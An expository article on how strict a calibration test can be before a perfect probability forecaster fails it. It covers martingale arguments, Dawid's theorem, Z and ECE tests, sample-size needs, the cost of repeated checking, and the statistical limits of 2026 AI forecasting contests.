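# How strict a calibration test can be before a perfect forecaster fails it

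## What it means for a stream of forecasts to be calibrated

A stream of forecasts is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For a weather forecaster, this means that rain falls on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on. A single 30% forecast is consistent with either rain or no rain. As *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) points out, only a collection of forecasts can be assessed.

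Even a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities will usually not match the observed frequencies exactly. Suppose a forecaster says 50% before each of 100 tosses of a fair coin. Exactly 50 heads come up only about 8% of the time, and on average the share of heads is almost 4 percentage points away from 50%. A tester who rejects anyone off by more than 4 points will reject this forecaster in about 37% of such records. Allowing 10 points reduces that to about 3.5%, but the tester will then pass, roughly 86% of the time, someone who says 50% about a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A tester has to make some allowance for chance, and the right amount depends on what the tester checks and how often.

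### The stream and its running totals

A stream is a sequence of forecasts and outcomes with no fixed end. At step t, the forecaster states a probability p_t for some event. Then the outcome Y_t arrives, equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The events may be unrelated.

A perfect forecaster is one whose stated probability always equals the true probability of the event given everything known at that moment, earlier outcomes included. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability* (1999), call such forecasts "ideal" and use them as the standard that any reasonable test ought to pass. Two running totals describe how the record compares with that standard:

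S_t = (Y_1 − p_1) + (Y_2 − p_2) + … + (Y_t − p_t)

V_t = p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2) + … + p_t(1 − p_t)

S_t is the cumulative error, which is positive when events have happened more often than the forecaster predicted. V_t is the accumulated variance, which measures how much S_t can vary by chance. A 50% forecast adds 0.25 to V_t, while a more confident 99% forecast adds only 0.0099. The typical size of S_t is the square root of V_t. After 100 forecasts of 50%, V_t is 25, so S_t is typically about 5 events above or below zero. After 100 forecasts of 99%, it is typically about 1 event above or below zero.

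The tolerance of a test is the largest average error, |S_t|/t, that the test accepts at time t. The tolerance may change as the record grows. A false alarm occurs when the test rejects a calibrated forecaster.

Both totals use only the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed. The tester doesn't need to know how the forecaster reached a number, or what the forecaster would have said if the outcomes had been different. Dawid and Vovk require this of any criterion for judging forecasts and call it the weak prequential principle ("prequential" is a blend of "predictive" and "sequential").

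### Why the outcomes need not be independent

Coin tosses are independent and have a constant probability, unlike most real streams of events. A wet day makes another wet day more likely, and a forecaster revises forecasts as news comes in. These differences don't affect whether a perfect forecaster is calibrated, and the reason takes only a few lines to explain.

Just before outcome t arrives, the previous total S_{t−1} and the forecast p_t are both settled numbers. The only unknown in S_t = S_{t−1} + Y_t − p_t is Y_t. For a perfect forecaster Y_t equals 1 with probability p_t, so its expected value, given the past, is p_t. Hence

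E[S_t | past] = S_{t−1} + p_t − p_t = S_{t−1}.

A martingale is a running total whose expected next value, given the past, equals its current value. The argument holds even if the forecasts change and the outcomes depend on one another, because p_t already accounts for any effect the past has on the next outcome.

The same reasoning gives the spread of S_t. After step s, the error Y_s − p_s is a fixed number, while the error at any later step t, Y_t − p_t, still has expected value zero. Their product therefore has expected value zero too, so a perfect forecaster's errors are uncorrelated even when the outcomes are strongly correlated. The cross terms in E[S_t²] vanish, leaving E[S_t²] = E[V_t], which is why V_t is the scale for judging the size of S_t.

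A coin with an unknown bias can be used to check the martingale property. Suppose the bias was drawn at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. After r heads in n tosses, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is (r + 1)/(n + 2), so the first forecast is 1/2. If heads comes up, S_1 = 1/2 and the next forecast is 2/3. S_2 will then be 5/6 with probability 2/3 or −1/6 with probability 1/3, which averages to 1/2, the value of S_1. The tosses are not independent for anyone who does not know the bias, since early heads are evidence of more heads to come, but the martingale property still holds at every step.

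Dawid and Vovk use the same coin to show what happens to a forecaster who does not update. Before the first toss, the probability that any given toss will land heads is 1/2, so a forecaster who always says 1/2 is always stating a correct unconditional probability. But the frequency of heads settles at the coin's bias, so the forecaster's average error settles at the distance between that bias and 1/2. Averaged over the possible coins, that distance is 25 percentage points.

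So the argument depends on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) states that an assessor who learns every earlier outcome before each new judgement always expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, an assessor who treats a set of events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated on them only if the assessor also regards them as independent. *Logical Induction* (2016), a work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, gives an extreme case in which a reasoner rightly assigns 50% to each of a billion linked sentences but is very badly calibrated because almost all of them turn out true.

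Outcomes that arrive late cause a milder version of the same problem. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) defines calibration for forecasts that look several steps ahead, but does not restrict how the errors of forecasts with overlapping waiting periods depend on one another. Ten forecasts about next year's economy may all miss together even if nothing was wrong with the ten probabilities. The martingale argument above applies directly only when each outcome arrives before the next forecast.

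### Overall, at each stated probability, and on every slice

The weakest notion of calibration is overall calibration, which requires the average error S_t/t to tend to zero. A forecaster can satisfy it while being badly wrong. Suppose rain falls on 80% of the days in one half of the record and on 20% in the other, but the forecaster says 20% on every day in the rainier half and 80% on every day in the drier half. The average forecast is 50% and rain falls on half of all days, so the errors cancel.

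This forecaster fails a test of calibration at each stated probability. The usual measure is what *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) calls the calibration score. It groups the record by announced forecast, compares each announced value with the average outcome in its group, and averages the squared gaps over all forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if this score tends to zero. When forecasts take many different values, most groups stay small, so testers sort the forecasts into bins. *Calibration and Approachability* (Pomatto) has the forecaster use the midpoints of m equal intervals and requires the long-run frequency in each interval to lie within half an interval's width of the midpoint. With ten intervals, that is 5 percentage points either way. This tolerance allows for the width of the bins, not for chance, so it does not shrink as the record grows.

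A forecaster can pass this check too and still miss an obvious pattern. Suppose it rains on 80% of days that follow a rainy day and 20% of days that follow a dry day. In the long run, half of all days are rainy. A forecaster who treats the days as tosses of a biased coin and uses the (r + 1)/(n + 2) rule will soon forecast about 50% every day, and it will rain on about 50% of those days. But a tester who looks only at days after rain will find that it rained on 80% of them, against a forecast of 50%.

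The days after rain are a slice, meaning a part of the record picked by a rule that the tester fixes before seeing the outcomes. The rule may use anything available when the forecast is made, including earlier outcomes and the forecast itself. Dawid, in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, gives the example of the third day following two successive rainy days, provided the forecast is below 50%. The rule may not use the outcome of the day being forecast, since a tester who could keep only the dry days would find a rain frequency of zero for any forecaster.

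Calibration on every slice includes the weaker notions. Overall calibration is calibration on the slice that contains every step, and calibration near 80% is calibration on the slice of forecasts between, say, 75% and 85%. The martingale argument also applies to each slice. If ξ_t is 1 when the rule picks step t and 0 otherwise, the sum of ξ_t(Y_t − p_t) is again a martingale for a perfect forecaster, because ξ_t is settled before the outcome.

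With enough slices, calibration nearly determines the probabilities themselves. Dawid (1985) showed in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that if two sequences of forecasts both meet the slice criterion on the same outcomes, they must agree in the limit. Calibration at each stated probability doesn't force this agreement. In the rain example, a forecaster who always says 50% passes that test, and so does one who says 80% after rain and 20% after a dry day, though only the second is perfect. Dawid's result applies to forecasts and slices limited to the same information, and a forecaster with access to radar could be better than either of these two.

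### Dawid's theorem

Dawid proved the central result about slices in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). His forecaster is a coherent Bayesian, someone who holds one joint probability distribution over everything that might be observed and forecasts each day by conditioning it on what has happened so far. For any slice rule of the kind just described, this forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the limit, meaning that if the slice never stops growing, the difference between the frequency of events in it and the average stated probability in it tends to zero.

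The proof uses the martingale property. If the nth error in the slice is divided by n, the running sum of the results is still a martingale, because each divisor is fixed before the outcome is known. The variance of a single error is at most 1/4, so the variance of the sum never exceeds (1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. A martingale whose variance stays bounded converges to a finite value with probability 1. By Kronecker's lemma, a standard result on series, the plain average of the errors then converges to zero.

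If the forecaster's distribution really governs the outcomes, the forecaster is perfect and the theorem describes what will happen. Otherwise, the certainty is only the forecaster's own. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that no distribution can be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. For any forecaster, one can construct a world in which the true chance is a fixed but wrong function of the forecast, so that, for instance, events given 70% happen 30% of the time. Dawid found the theorem disturbing because miscalibrated forecasters are common, yet coherence requires each of them to assign probability zero to their own miscalibration. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* later took up his question of whether such certainty can be rational.

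The case of the perfect forecaster matters more for test design than this dispute does. In that case, the theorem holds whatever the true probabilities are and however the outcomes depend on one another, so a tester can rely on it without a theory of the weather.

### From a limit to a test

The theorem does not supply a tolerance. Suppose a forecaster says 90% a million times and the event never happens. The cumulative error is −900,000. If the next billion forecasts matched their outcomes exactly, the average error would fall below a tenth of a percentage point, and it would keep falling toward zero if later forecasts did the same. The first million forecasts are therefore compatible with perfect calibration in the limit. Joseph Kadane made this objection in a comment printed with Dawid's paper: "no finite initial sequence constrains a limit in any way." *The calibration question* (1984)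 went further and dismissed the limiting criterion as irrelevant to judging the probability of any event.

A usable test therefore needs a stated tolerance at each time t, and the first half of the problem is to find how small that tolerance can be. A constant tolerance of 1 point is too loose, since someone who overstates every probability by 0.9 points would pass in the long run. The tolerance has to shrink over time, but if it shrinks too fast, chance alone will carry a perfect forecaster outside it. For forecasts of 50%, the typical average error at time t is 1/(2√t), which is 5 points at t = 100 and half a point at t = 10,000. Dawid's proof also shows that the average error eventually stays below t^(−α) for any α less than 1/2, but it doesn't show when this begins. The critical rate must be close to 1/√t, and the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem on how far sums of random errors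 stray, gives that rate.

A calibration test must also define what it means for a perfect forecaster to pass. Ordinarily, the tester picks a date in advance, checks once, and accepts a chance of, say, 5% that a perfect forecaster will fail. Arnold and colleagues describe a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. She can no longer use the ordinary test, because the data prompted the early look. If she waits the full year instead, the bias may reverse in the second half, cancel out, and go undetected.

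When an AI system issues probabilities continuously, a new outcome can arrive every minute, and a person or program is always checking the system's calibration. With a tolerance suited to one yearly check, a system with nothing wrong with it would eventually fail, but a tolerance loose enough to prevent every false alarm would miss real faults.

When forecasts are checked constantly, a stricter sense of survival is suitable, in which the perfect forecaster has a 95% probability of never leaving the tolerance, however long the stream runs. No useful test can raise that probability to 100%. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 probability of landing heads ten times in a row, and every other finite sequence of tosses also has a positive probability, so any test that can reject a forecaster of 50% after finitely many tosses will sometimes reject a perfect one. Pomatto similarly distinguishes the calibration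 test in the limit, which a perfect forecaster passes with probability 1, from tests that decide in finite time and pass a perfect forecaster with probability 1 − ε. The perfect forecaster can meet a weaker requirement with probability 1, which is to leave the tolerance only finitely many times and then stay inside it, but the tester never learns which violation was the last.

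## How much error chance alone puts in a finished record

In the simplest case, the tester decides in advance how many forecasts to collect, waits for all the outcomes, and then checks once whether the error is larger than chance would usually produce. The figures below hold only for a single planned check. A tester who looks every week and stops when the result seems bad will reject far more than the nominal 5% of perfect forecasters.

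### The Z test

After n forecasts, the cumulative error S_n of a perfect forecaster is typically about √V_n in size, so the obvious test divides one by the other:

Z = S_n / √V_n

On a long record, Z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid proved this in *On Testing the Validity of Sequential Probability Forecasts* (1993) without assuming that the outcomes are independent. A tester who rejects when |Z| exceeds 1.96 uses a tolerance of 1.96√V_n/n.

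Suppose a forecaster says 80% a hundred times and the event happens 72 times. Then S_n = −8, V_n = 16 and Z = −2, so the test rejects. Under the normal approximation, a perfect forecaster would miss by at least this much 4.6% of the time. The exact figure for independent outcomes is 6%, so the exact calculation is worth doing when a result is this close to the threshold.

The normal approximation is less reliable for very confident forecasts, because it depends on the size of V_n, which can still be small when there are many forecasts. A hundred forecasts of 99% have a V_n of only 0.99, about the same as four coin tosses. Three misses are enough to push Z past −1.96, and a perfect forecaster has three or more misses in 8% of such records. The test also can't detect excessive caution in these records, because even with no misses Z is only about 1.

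V_n must also not depend too closely on how the forecaster has been doing. Suppose the questions are coin tosses until Z first leaves the ±1.96 band and near-certainties from then on. Z then hardly moves, so a single check at the end catches almost every excursion that a check after each toss would have caught. A tester can avoid this by fixing V_n in advance instead of n, and checking when the record reaches that value.

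The Z test looks only at overall calibration, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Take an overconfident forecaster who says 80% five hundred times about events that happen 70% of the time, and 20% five hundred times about events that happen 30% of the time. S_n is about zero. The remedy is to give each error a weight w_t, which the tester must settle before the outcome arrives:

Z_w = Σ w_t(Y_t − p_t) / √(Σ w_t² p_t(1 − p_t))

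By the same martingale argument, Z_w is also approximately standard normal for a perfect forecaster. Setting w_t to 1 on a slice and 0 elsewhere tests that slice. Setting w_t = p_t − 1/2 tests for overconfidence, and the forecaster in the example would score about −7.9.

### The calibration error a perfect forecaster shows

Evaluations of AI models often report the expected calibration error (ECE) instead of Z. It resembles Foster and Hart's calibration score, but averages the sizes of the gaps in the bins instead of their squares, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts. Because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, chance errors in different bins can't cancel, so even a perfect forecaster will almost always have an ECE above zero.

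How far above zero follows from a short calculation. Suppose ten bins of equal width each hold n/10 forecasts. In a bin with forecasts near p, the gap between forecast and frequency has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/(n/10)). The average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. So

expected ECE ≈ 0.80 × √(10/n) × (the average of √(p(1 − p)) over the bins).

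With bin midpoints of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, the last factor is about 0.397. The constants then multiply to almost exactly 1, so with ten equally filled bins, a perfect forecaster's ECE is about 1/√n. That is 0.10 for 100 forecasts, 0.032 for 1,000 and 0.010 for 10,000.

An ECE of 0.05 is therefore half of what chance produces on 100 forecasts and five times what it produces on 10,000. Published ECEs from records of different lengths aren't comparable without adjusting for chance. For n forecasts in K equally filled bins, the rule becomes 0.32√(K/n), so going from ten bins to twenty raises the chance level by about 40%. Forecasts near 0% and 100% lower the chance level because their outcomes vary less.

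The calibration score shrinks faster because it uses the squared gaps. Its expected value for a perfect forecaster is K/n times the average of p(1 − p). With ten equally filled bins, that is about 1.7/n, or 0.017 for 100 forecasts and 0.0017 for 1,000.

### Redrawing the outcomes

Real forecasts rarely fill the bins evenly, and a tester needs the whole range of ECEs that chance can produce, not only the average. Simulation handles both problems. The tester keeps the forecasts and bins fixed and replaces each outcome with a random one that equals 1 with the forecast probability. The ECE of this artificial record is one draw from the chance distribution. After 10,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial ECEs at least as large as the real one. It estimates the probability that a perfect forecaster would have an ECE at least that large. With that many repetitions, a p-value near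 0.05 is accurate to about half a percentage point.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used this method on estimates from language models. They had each model play a panel of five experts and estimate how often various AI agents succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The panel saw all the results on a benchmark except the one it was estimating. The simulation then used the estimate as the probability of success on every task behind the withheld result, and redrew the number of successes 10,000 times.

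On BountyBench and Cybench, where each success rate rests on 40 tasks, the five models had ECEs between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. All fell inside the range that covers 95% of the chance values, whose upper end was between 3.7 and 4.8 points. GPT-5.1 on Cybench came closest to failing, with a p-value of 0.10. On CyberGym, where each rate rests on 1,507 tasks, the ECEs were about the same size, between 2.1 and 4.5 points, but the upper end of the chance range was only 0.6 points, so every model failed. Claude Opus 4.1 passed on Cybench with an ECE of 3.0 points and failed on CyberGym with a lower ECE of 2.2 points.

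The 1/√n rule gives nearly the same result. The three benchmarks have 1,200, 800 and 34,661 task results, so a perfect forecaster would average about 2.9, 3.5 and 0.5 points of error on them. Lorenz and Fritz describe the CyberGym result as small but detectable miscalibration, which seems right. The passes on the other two benchmarks are weaker evidence, because those tests could easily have missed miscalibration as large as CyberGym's.

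The method assumes that the redrawn outcomes are independent, but all the agents in this study attempted the same tasks. If those tasks turned out unexpectedly hard for several agents, their results would shift together. The method also holds the forecasts fixed, which is an approximation when forecasts respond to earlier outcomes, because different outcomes would have led to different forecasts.

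Redrawing outcomes is also different from bootstrapping, which resamples the questions together with their real outcomes. A bootstrap estimates how uncertain a score is, but it doesn't show what a perfect forecaster would have scored. Resampling also adds noise to the noise already in the record, so bootstrapped ECEs tend to be higher than the observed one.

### How many forecasts a test needs

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate may still be useless if it rarely catches a bad forecaster. The probability of catching a given fault is the test's power, and testers commonly aim for 80%. If the true bias lies exactly 1.96 standard deviations from zero, the test catches it only half the time. For 80% power the bias has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations out, at 2.8. Solving for the number of forecasts gives

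n ≈ 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d²,

where d is the bias and 7.85 is 2.8 squared, before rounding. For a bias of 3 points near 50%, this is 7.85 × 0.25/0.0009, or about 2,200 forecasts. Halving the bias quadruples the number, and catching a 1-point bias takes nearly 20,000.

| Independent forecasts near 50% | 95% chance band for the average error | Bias that the test catches 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
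| 100 | ±9.8 points | 14 points |
| 300 | ±5.7 points | 8.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 2,200 | ±2.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 1.4 points |

A bias of a given size takes fewer forecasts to detect when the forecasts are confident. Near 90%, detecting a 3-point bias takes roughly 800 forecasts. But the bias is also more serious there, since someone who says 90% when the truth is 87% will be wrong 13% of the time instead of 10%, which is 30% more often than expected.

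These numbers apply to a bias that affects the whole record. If it affects only the forecasts near 50%, the tester needs 2,200 forecasts in that range, and perhaps 22,000 altogether.

They also assume that the errors are uncorrelated. The martingale argument guarantees this when each outcome is known before the next forecast is made, but forecasting contests usually have many questions open at once. If the errors on n such questions have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of S_n grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 300 questions, a correlation of only 0.01 makes this factor about 4, which doubles the chance band from ±5.7 points to ±11.3, as wide as it would be for about 75 independent questions. One economic surprise could produce that much correlation, and the contest's organisers probably couldn't measure it from a single season.

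### Why a Brier score comparison is not a calibration test

Most contests for AI forecasters report overall accuracy, commonly with the Brier score, which is the average of (p_t − Y_t)², so lower is better. If a forecaster says p and the true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the forecaster's error. The second comes from the question, and nobody can reduce it without better information. A perfect forecaster averages 0.25 on coin tosses and about 0.01 on events with a 99% chance, so you can tell very little about calibration from a Brier score alone.

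Murphy's decomposition, a standard identity from 1973, splits the score further:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened overall. Reliability is the calibration score, and its ideal value is zero. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. The identity is exact when all forecasts in a bin are equal. Lorenz and Fritz found an uncertainty of 0.163, a reliability of 0.006 and a resolution of 0.040 for the two commercial models in their study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which gives a Brier score of about 0.129. These models differed from a constant forecast mainly in resolution.

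A forecaster can do well on calibration and badly on resolution, or the reverse. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and compared them with a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of "yes". The constant forecast is calibrated by construction but has no resolution. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 on, it scored 0.216. Four Claude models did better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192, so they clearly added information. That doesn't show that their probabilities were calibrated, because a model with good information can beat the constant forecast even if it is overconfident.

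There is a way to turn the Brier score into a calibration test. If the forecaster is perfect, the expected score equals the average of p_t(1 − p_t), which anyone can compute from the forecasts alone. The difference between the actual and the expected score on one question is

(Y_t − p_t)² − p_t(1 − p_t) = (Y_t − p_t)(1 − 2p_t),

so this is the weighted Z test again, with w_t = 1 − 2p_t. The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed it in 1986. An organiser who already publishes Brier scores could publish this second average next to them at almost no cost.

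Comparing two forecasters can detect small differences between them even on short records. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) shows that if they give probabilities b and p for an event whose true probability is q, the difference between their Brier scores has variance 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². When the two forecasts are close, most of the luck in the outcome affects both scores equally and cancels. A calibration test examines only one forecaster, so this luck does not cancel.

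### What the AI forecasting contests of 2026 measured

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a tournament series called FutureEval in which AI programs compete with each other and with ten professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. The organisers picked the ten best bots using the questions the professionals hadn't answered, then compared those bots' combined forecasts with the professionals' combined forecasts. The bots' head-to-head score was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the bots did worse. A year earlier, they had been 20 points behind over 93 questions.

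The spring interval supports calling the two teams close, which would have been hard to do six months ago, and it rules out a gap anywhere near 20 points. It doesn't measure calibration, because the score depends only on which team gave more probability to what happened. Only 63 of the shared questions were yes-or-no questions. For 63 forecasts near 50%, the chance band for the average error is ±12 points, and a perfect forecaster would show a ten-bin ECE of about 0.13. At 63 yes-or-no questions per season and three seasons a year, collecting enough to catch a 3-point bias would take more than eleven years.

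The summer round had 274 bots. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the ten best were 0.26 points behind the professionals, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, against 1.8 in the spring, so the summer result is less precise even though it looks closer to a tie. A true gap of 6 points in either direction would still fit the summer data. Wilson found no significant change between the two seasons.

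*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) examined the calibration of seven language models that forecast a home win, a draw or an away win for all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Each model forecast every match at three different times, with and without web search, and with two kinds of prompt, for a total of 8,736 forecasts. The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546 on a three-outcome scale where equal probabilities score 0.667. None of the 21 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

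The paper describes its calibration curves as broadly following the diagonal, with deviations in several probability ranges, and finds no consistent bias. But the 8,736 forecasts cover only 104 matches. Treating the forecasts as independent would give a chance band of ±1 point for probabilities near 50%, when the correct band is nearly ±10. Averaging the seven models doesn't narrow the band much, because their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.943 and were all scored against the same results. The band is even wider within a single probability range, which holds only some of the matches. The deviations could easily be chance, and a real bias of 5 points could have gone unnoticed.

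The same 104 matches were enough to detect a much smaller effect on accuracy. Web search improved the average Brier score by 0.023 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.040). Schröder and colleagues compared forecasts with and without search on the same matches, so most of the chance error cancelled out.

Foresight Arena, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov designed, scores AI agents by how much their Brier score beats that of the Polymarket price. Its power analysis assumes that an agent's forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 points, and uses a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. Under these assumptions, detecting a true edge of 0.02 takes 348 questions, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392. An agent with the smaller edge moves 15 points away from the price when about 11 would have been right. A perfect forecaster who differs from the price by 10 points also has an edge of 0.01,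 but would need only about 620 questions, because smaller differences from the price make the score less noisy.

The paper's leaderboard comes from a simulation of 350 questions and uses the names of real models as placeholders, but it still illustrates how easily chance can be mistaken for calibration. The five simulated language-model agents had reliability terms between 0.0051 and 0.0123. With ten bins and questions of this difficulty, a perfect forecaster's reliability term would average about 0.0057 and exceed 0.0104 in one record out of twenty. The paper attributes one agent's edge to superior calibration because its reliability term was 0.0051 and the market's was 0.0079, but chance alone moves each of those figures by about 0.0025.

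The most prominent claim of the year came from *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench compares them with AI systems on questions from prediction platforms and questions generated automatically from data series such as economic statistics. The best AI system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for equal accuracy. Submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

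A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, since almost any two would be indistinguishable on a short enough record. Showing parity requires an interval for the difference between them that is narrow enough to exclude gaps that matter. The Forecasting Research Institute says that many of the intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. It adds that it last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

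Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed the scores from the published data. The human benchmark is a set of forecasts that 39 superforecasters made in one round in July 2024. Of the questions they forecast, 57 from prediction platforms and 521 from data series have resolved. On the 57 platform questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083. If they were calibrated, the average of p(1 − p) was also about 0.083, which gives a chance band of ±7.5 points for their average error. The 521 data-series questions would narrow the band considerably if they were independent, but up to eight of them can come from the same series at different dates.

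The benchmark also shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline. Dominus tested 527 entries against that price and, after allowing for the number of tests, found that 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells superforecasting services, points out that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with market prices. A system that copies a well-calibrated price will also be well calibrated, so even a much longer record of this kind couldn't show that it had worked out the probabilities itself.

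Rankings in open tournaments are even weaker evidence. In August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, compared such results to exhibition matches.

The table shows what we could learn about calibration from each record. The bands assume independent yes-or-no forecasts near 50%, so they are too wide for confident forecasts and too narrow for questions whose outcomes share a cause.

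| Record | Questions | What the organisers compare | Chance band for average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval, spring 2026 | 63 yes-or-no questions out of 99 shared | Bots with professionals | ±12.3 points |
| LLM-SoccerArena | 104 matches | Models with each other; calibration curves | ±9.6 points |
| Foresight Arena (planned) | 350 | Agents with the market price | ±5.2 points |
| ForecastBench, human baseline | 57 market questions | AI systems with superforecasters | ±13.0 points |
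| Li and colleagues, from mid-2025 | 1,502 | Models with a constant forecast and with each other | ±2.5 points |

Only the last of these is long enough to reveal a bias of 4 points with any confidence. Li and colleagues also report reliability separately from the overall score, and chance would contribute only about 0.001 to that term. But they gave the models only the question, with no web search, and the newest models they tested came out in late 2025. Their record is evidence about the probabilities those models produce from memory. The systems that came close to the professionals in 2026 search for news and combine many forecasts, and the contests where they came close were too short to test their calibration to within a few points.

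## The strictest tolerance a perfect forecaster survives for ever

The chance bands in the previous section apply to one check on a date fixed in advance. A tester who follows a live stream checks repeatedly, and each check gives a perfect forecaster another chance to fail. To pass every check, the forecaster needs a wider tolerance than for a single check. How much wider depends on how the chances of failing add up over time.

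### What happens when a 5% test is repeated

Suppose a tester plans to collect 1,000 forecasts, but calculates Z after every 200 and rejects the forecaster as soon as Z falls outside ±1.96. A perfect forecaster then fails about 14% of the time instead of 5%. With ten equally spaced checks, the failure rate is 19%. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published calculations of this kind in 1969, and DeMets and Lan (1994) describe the method in *Interim Analysis*. It tracks the distribution of the running total among records that have not yet failed, adds the next batch of data, removes the records that now fall outside the limits, and repeats.

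Simulated clinical trials of two equally good treatments give the same rates. *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Skovlund, 1998) found about 14% false positives with five analyses, and the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports 19% with ten.

Successive values of Z share most of their data, so five checks raise the error rate by less than a factor of five. The correlation between Z at time s and Z at a later time t is √(V_s/V_t). For forecasts of 50%, that is 0.95 between the 100th and 110th outcomes, 0.71 between the 100th and 200th, and 0.1 between the 100th and 10,000th. A perfect forecaster therefore gets a substantially new chance to fail each time the record grows by some factor, such as two, rather than at every check.

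A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) shows this pattern. It compared two groups of pupils with no real difference between them, testing for a difference after every ten pupils added to each group, up to 1,000 per group. The first ten checks produced false positives in 19.5% of runs and all 100 checks in 37.6%, so the last 90 added slightly less than the first ten.

If a tester checks after every outcome, the normal approximation implies that about 9% of the surviving perfect forecasters will fail each time V_t doubles. This percentage doesn't decline as the record grows. Extrapolating from the 37.6% false-alarm rate at 100 checks gives a rate of about 80% after a million checks and above 90% after a billion.

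The probability that a perfect forecaster fails at least once tends to 100% as testing continues. If the tester checks only after 100 outcomes, 10,000, a million, and so on, the Z values are nearly independent, and each falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. The probability of passing n such checks is therefore about 0.95^n, which is below one half by the 14th check and tends to zero.

*Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments that compare two versions of a web page, also examined a plausible fix. The experimenter stops only if the result is significant at 5% and the experiment has already reached the sample size that a calculator gives for the effect observed so far. After 10,000 observations, the false-alarm rate under this rule was still more than twice the intended rate.

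Clinical trials solve the problem by using a stricter threshold at every check. DeMets and Lan give a threshold of 2.41 to keep the overall rate at 5% with five checks. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives 2.56 for ten checks. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson had already found that testing at a level of 1.07% at each of ten checks keeps the overall rate at about 5%.

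These thresholds work because the trial has a last check. On an endless stream, every forecaster eventually fails at any constant threshold, though this may take very long if the threshold is high. With a threshold of 3, about 0.8% of the surviving forecasters fail each time V_t doubles, or 15% while V_t grows a millionfold. A perfect forecaster can survive for ever only if the threshold keeps rising.

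### The law of the iterated logarithm

A rough count shows how fast the threshold has to rise. If each doubling of V_t adds roughly one new chance to fail, the number of chances so far is proportional to log V_t (all logarithms here are natural). A standard normal variable exceeds a high threshold c with a probability of roughly e^(−c²/2). If the threshold at the kth chance is √(2 log k), that probability is about 1/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, but it becomes finite if the terms shrink even slightly faster, like 1/k^1.01. So √(2 log k) is close to the dividing line between failing infinitely often and failing finitely often. Replacing k with log V_t gives a threshold of √(2 log log V_t) standard deviations.

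The law of the iterated logarithm makes this exact. For a perfect forecaster whose V_t grows without limit, with probability 1,

lim sup S_t / √(2V_t log log V_t) = 1 and lim inf S_t / √(2V_t log log V_t) = −1.

The lim sup is the highest level that the ratio keeps returning to or approaching. If a tester raises the curve √(2V_t log log V_t) by 1%, the cumulative error will cross it only finitely many times. If the tester lowers it by 1%, the error will cross both the curve and its mirror image below zero infinitely many times.

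Khinchin proved the law for coin tosses in 1924, and Kolmogorov extended it in 1929 to independent variables that need not have the same distribution. Real forecasts need a version for martingales, which Stout supplied in *A martingale analogue of Kolmogorov's law of the iterated logarithm* (1970).

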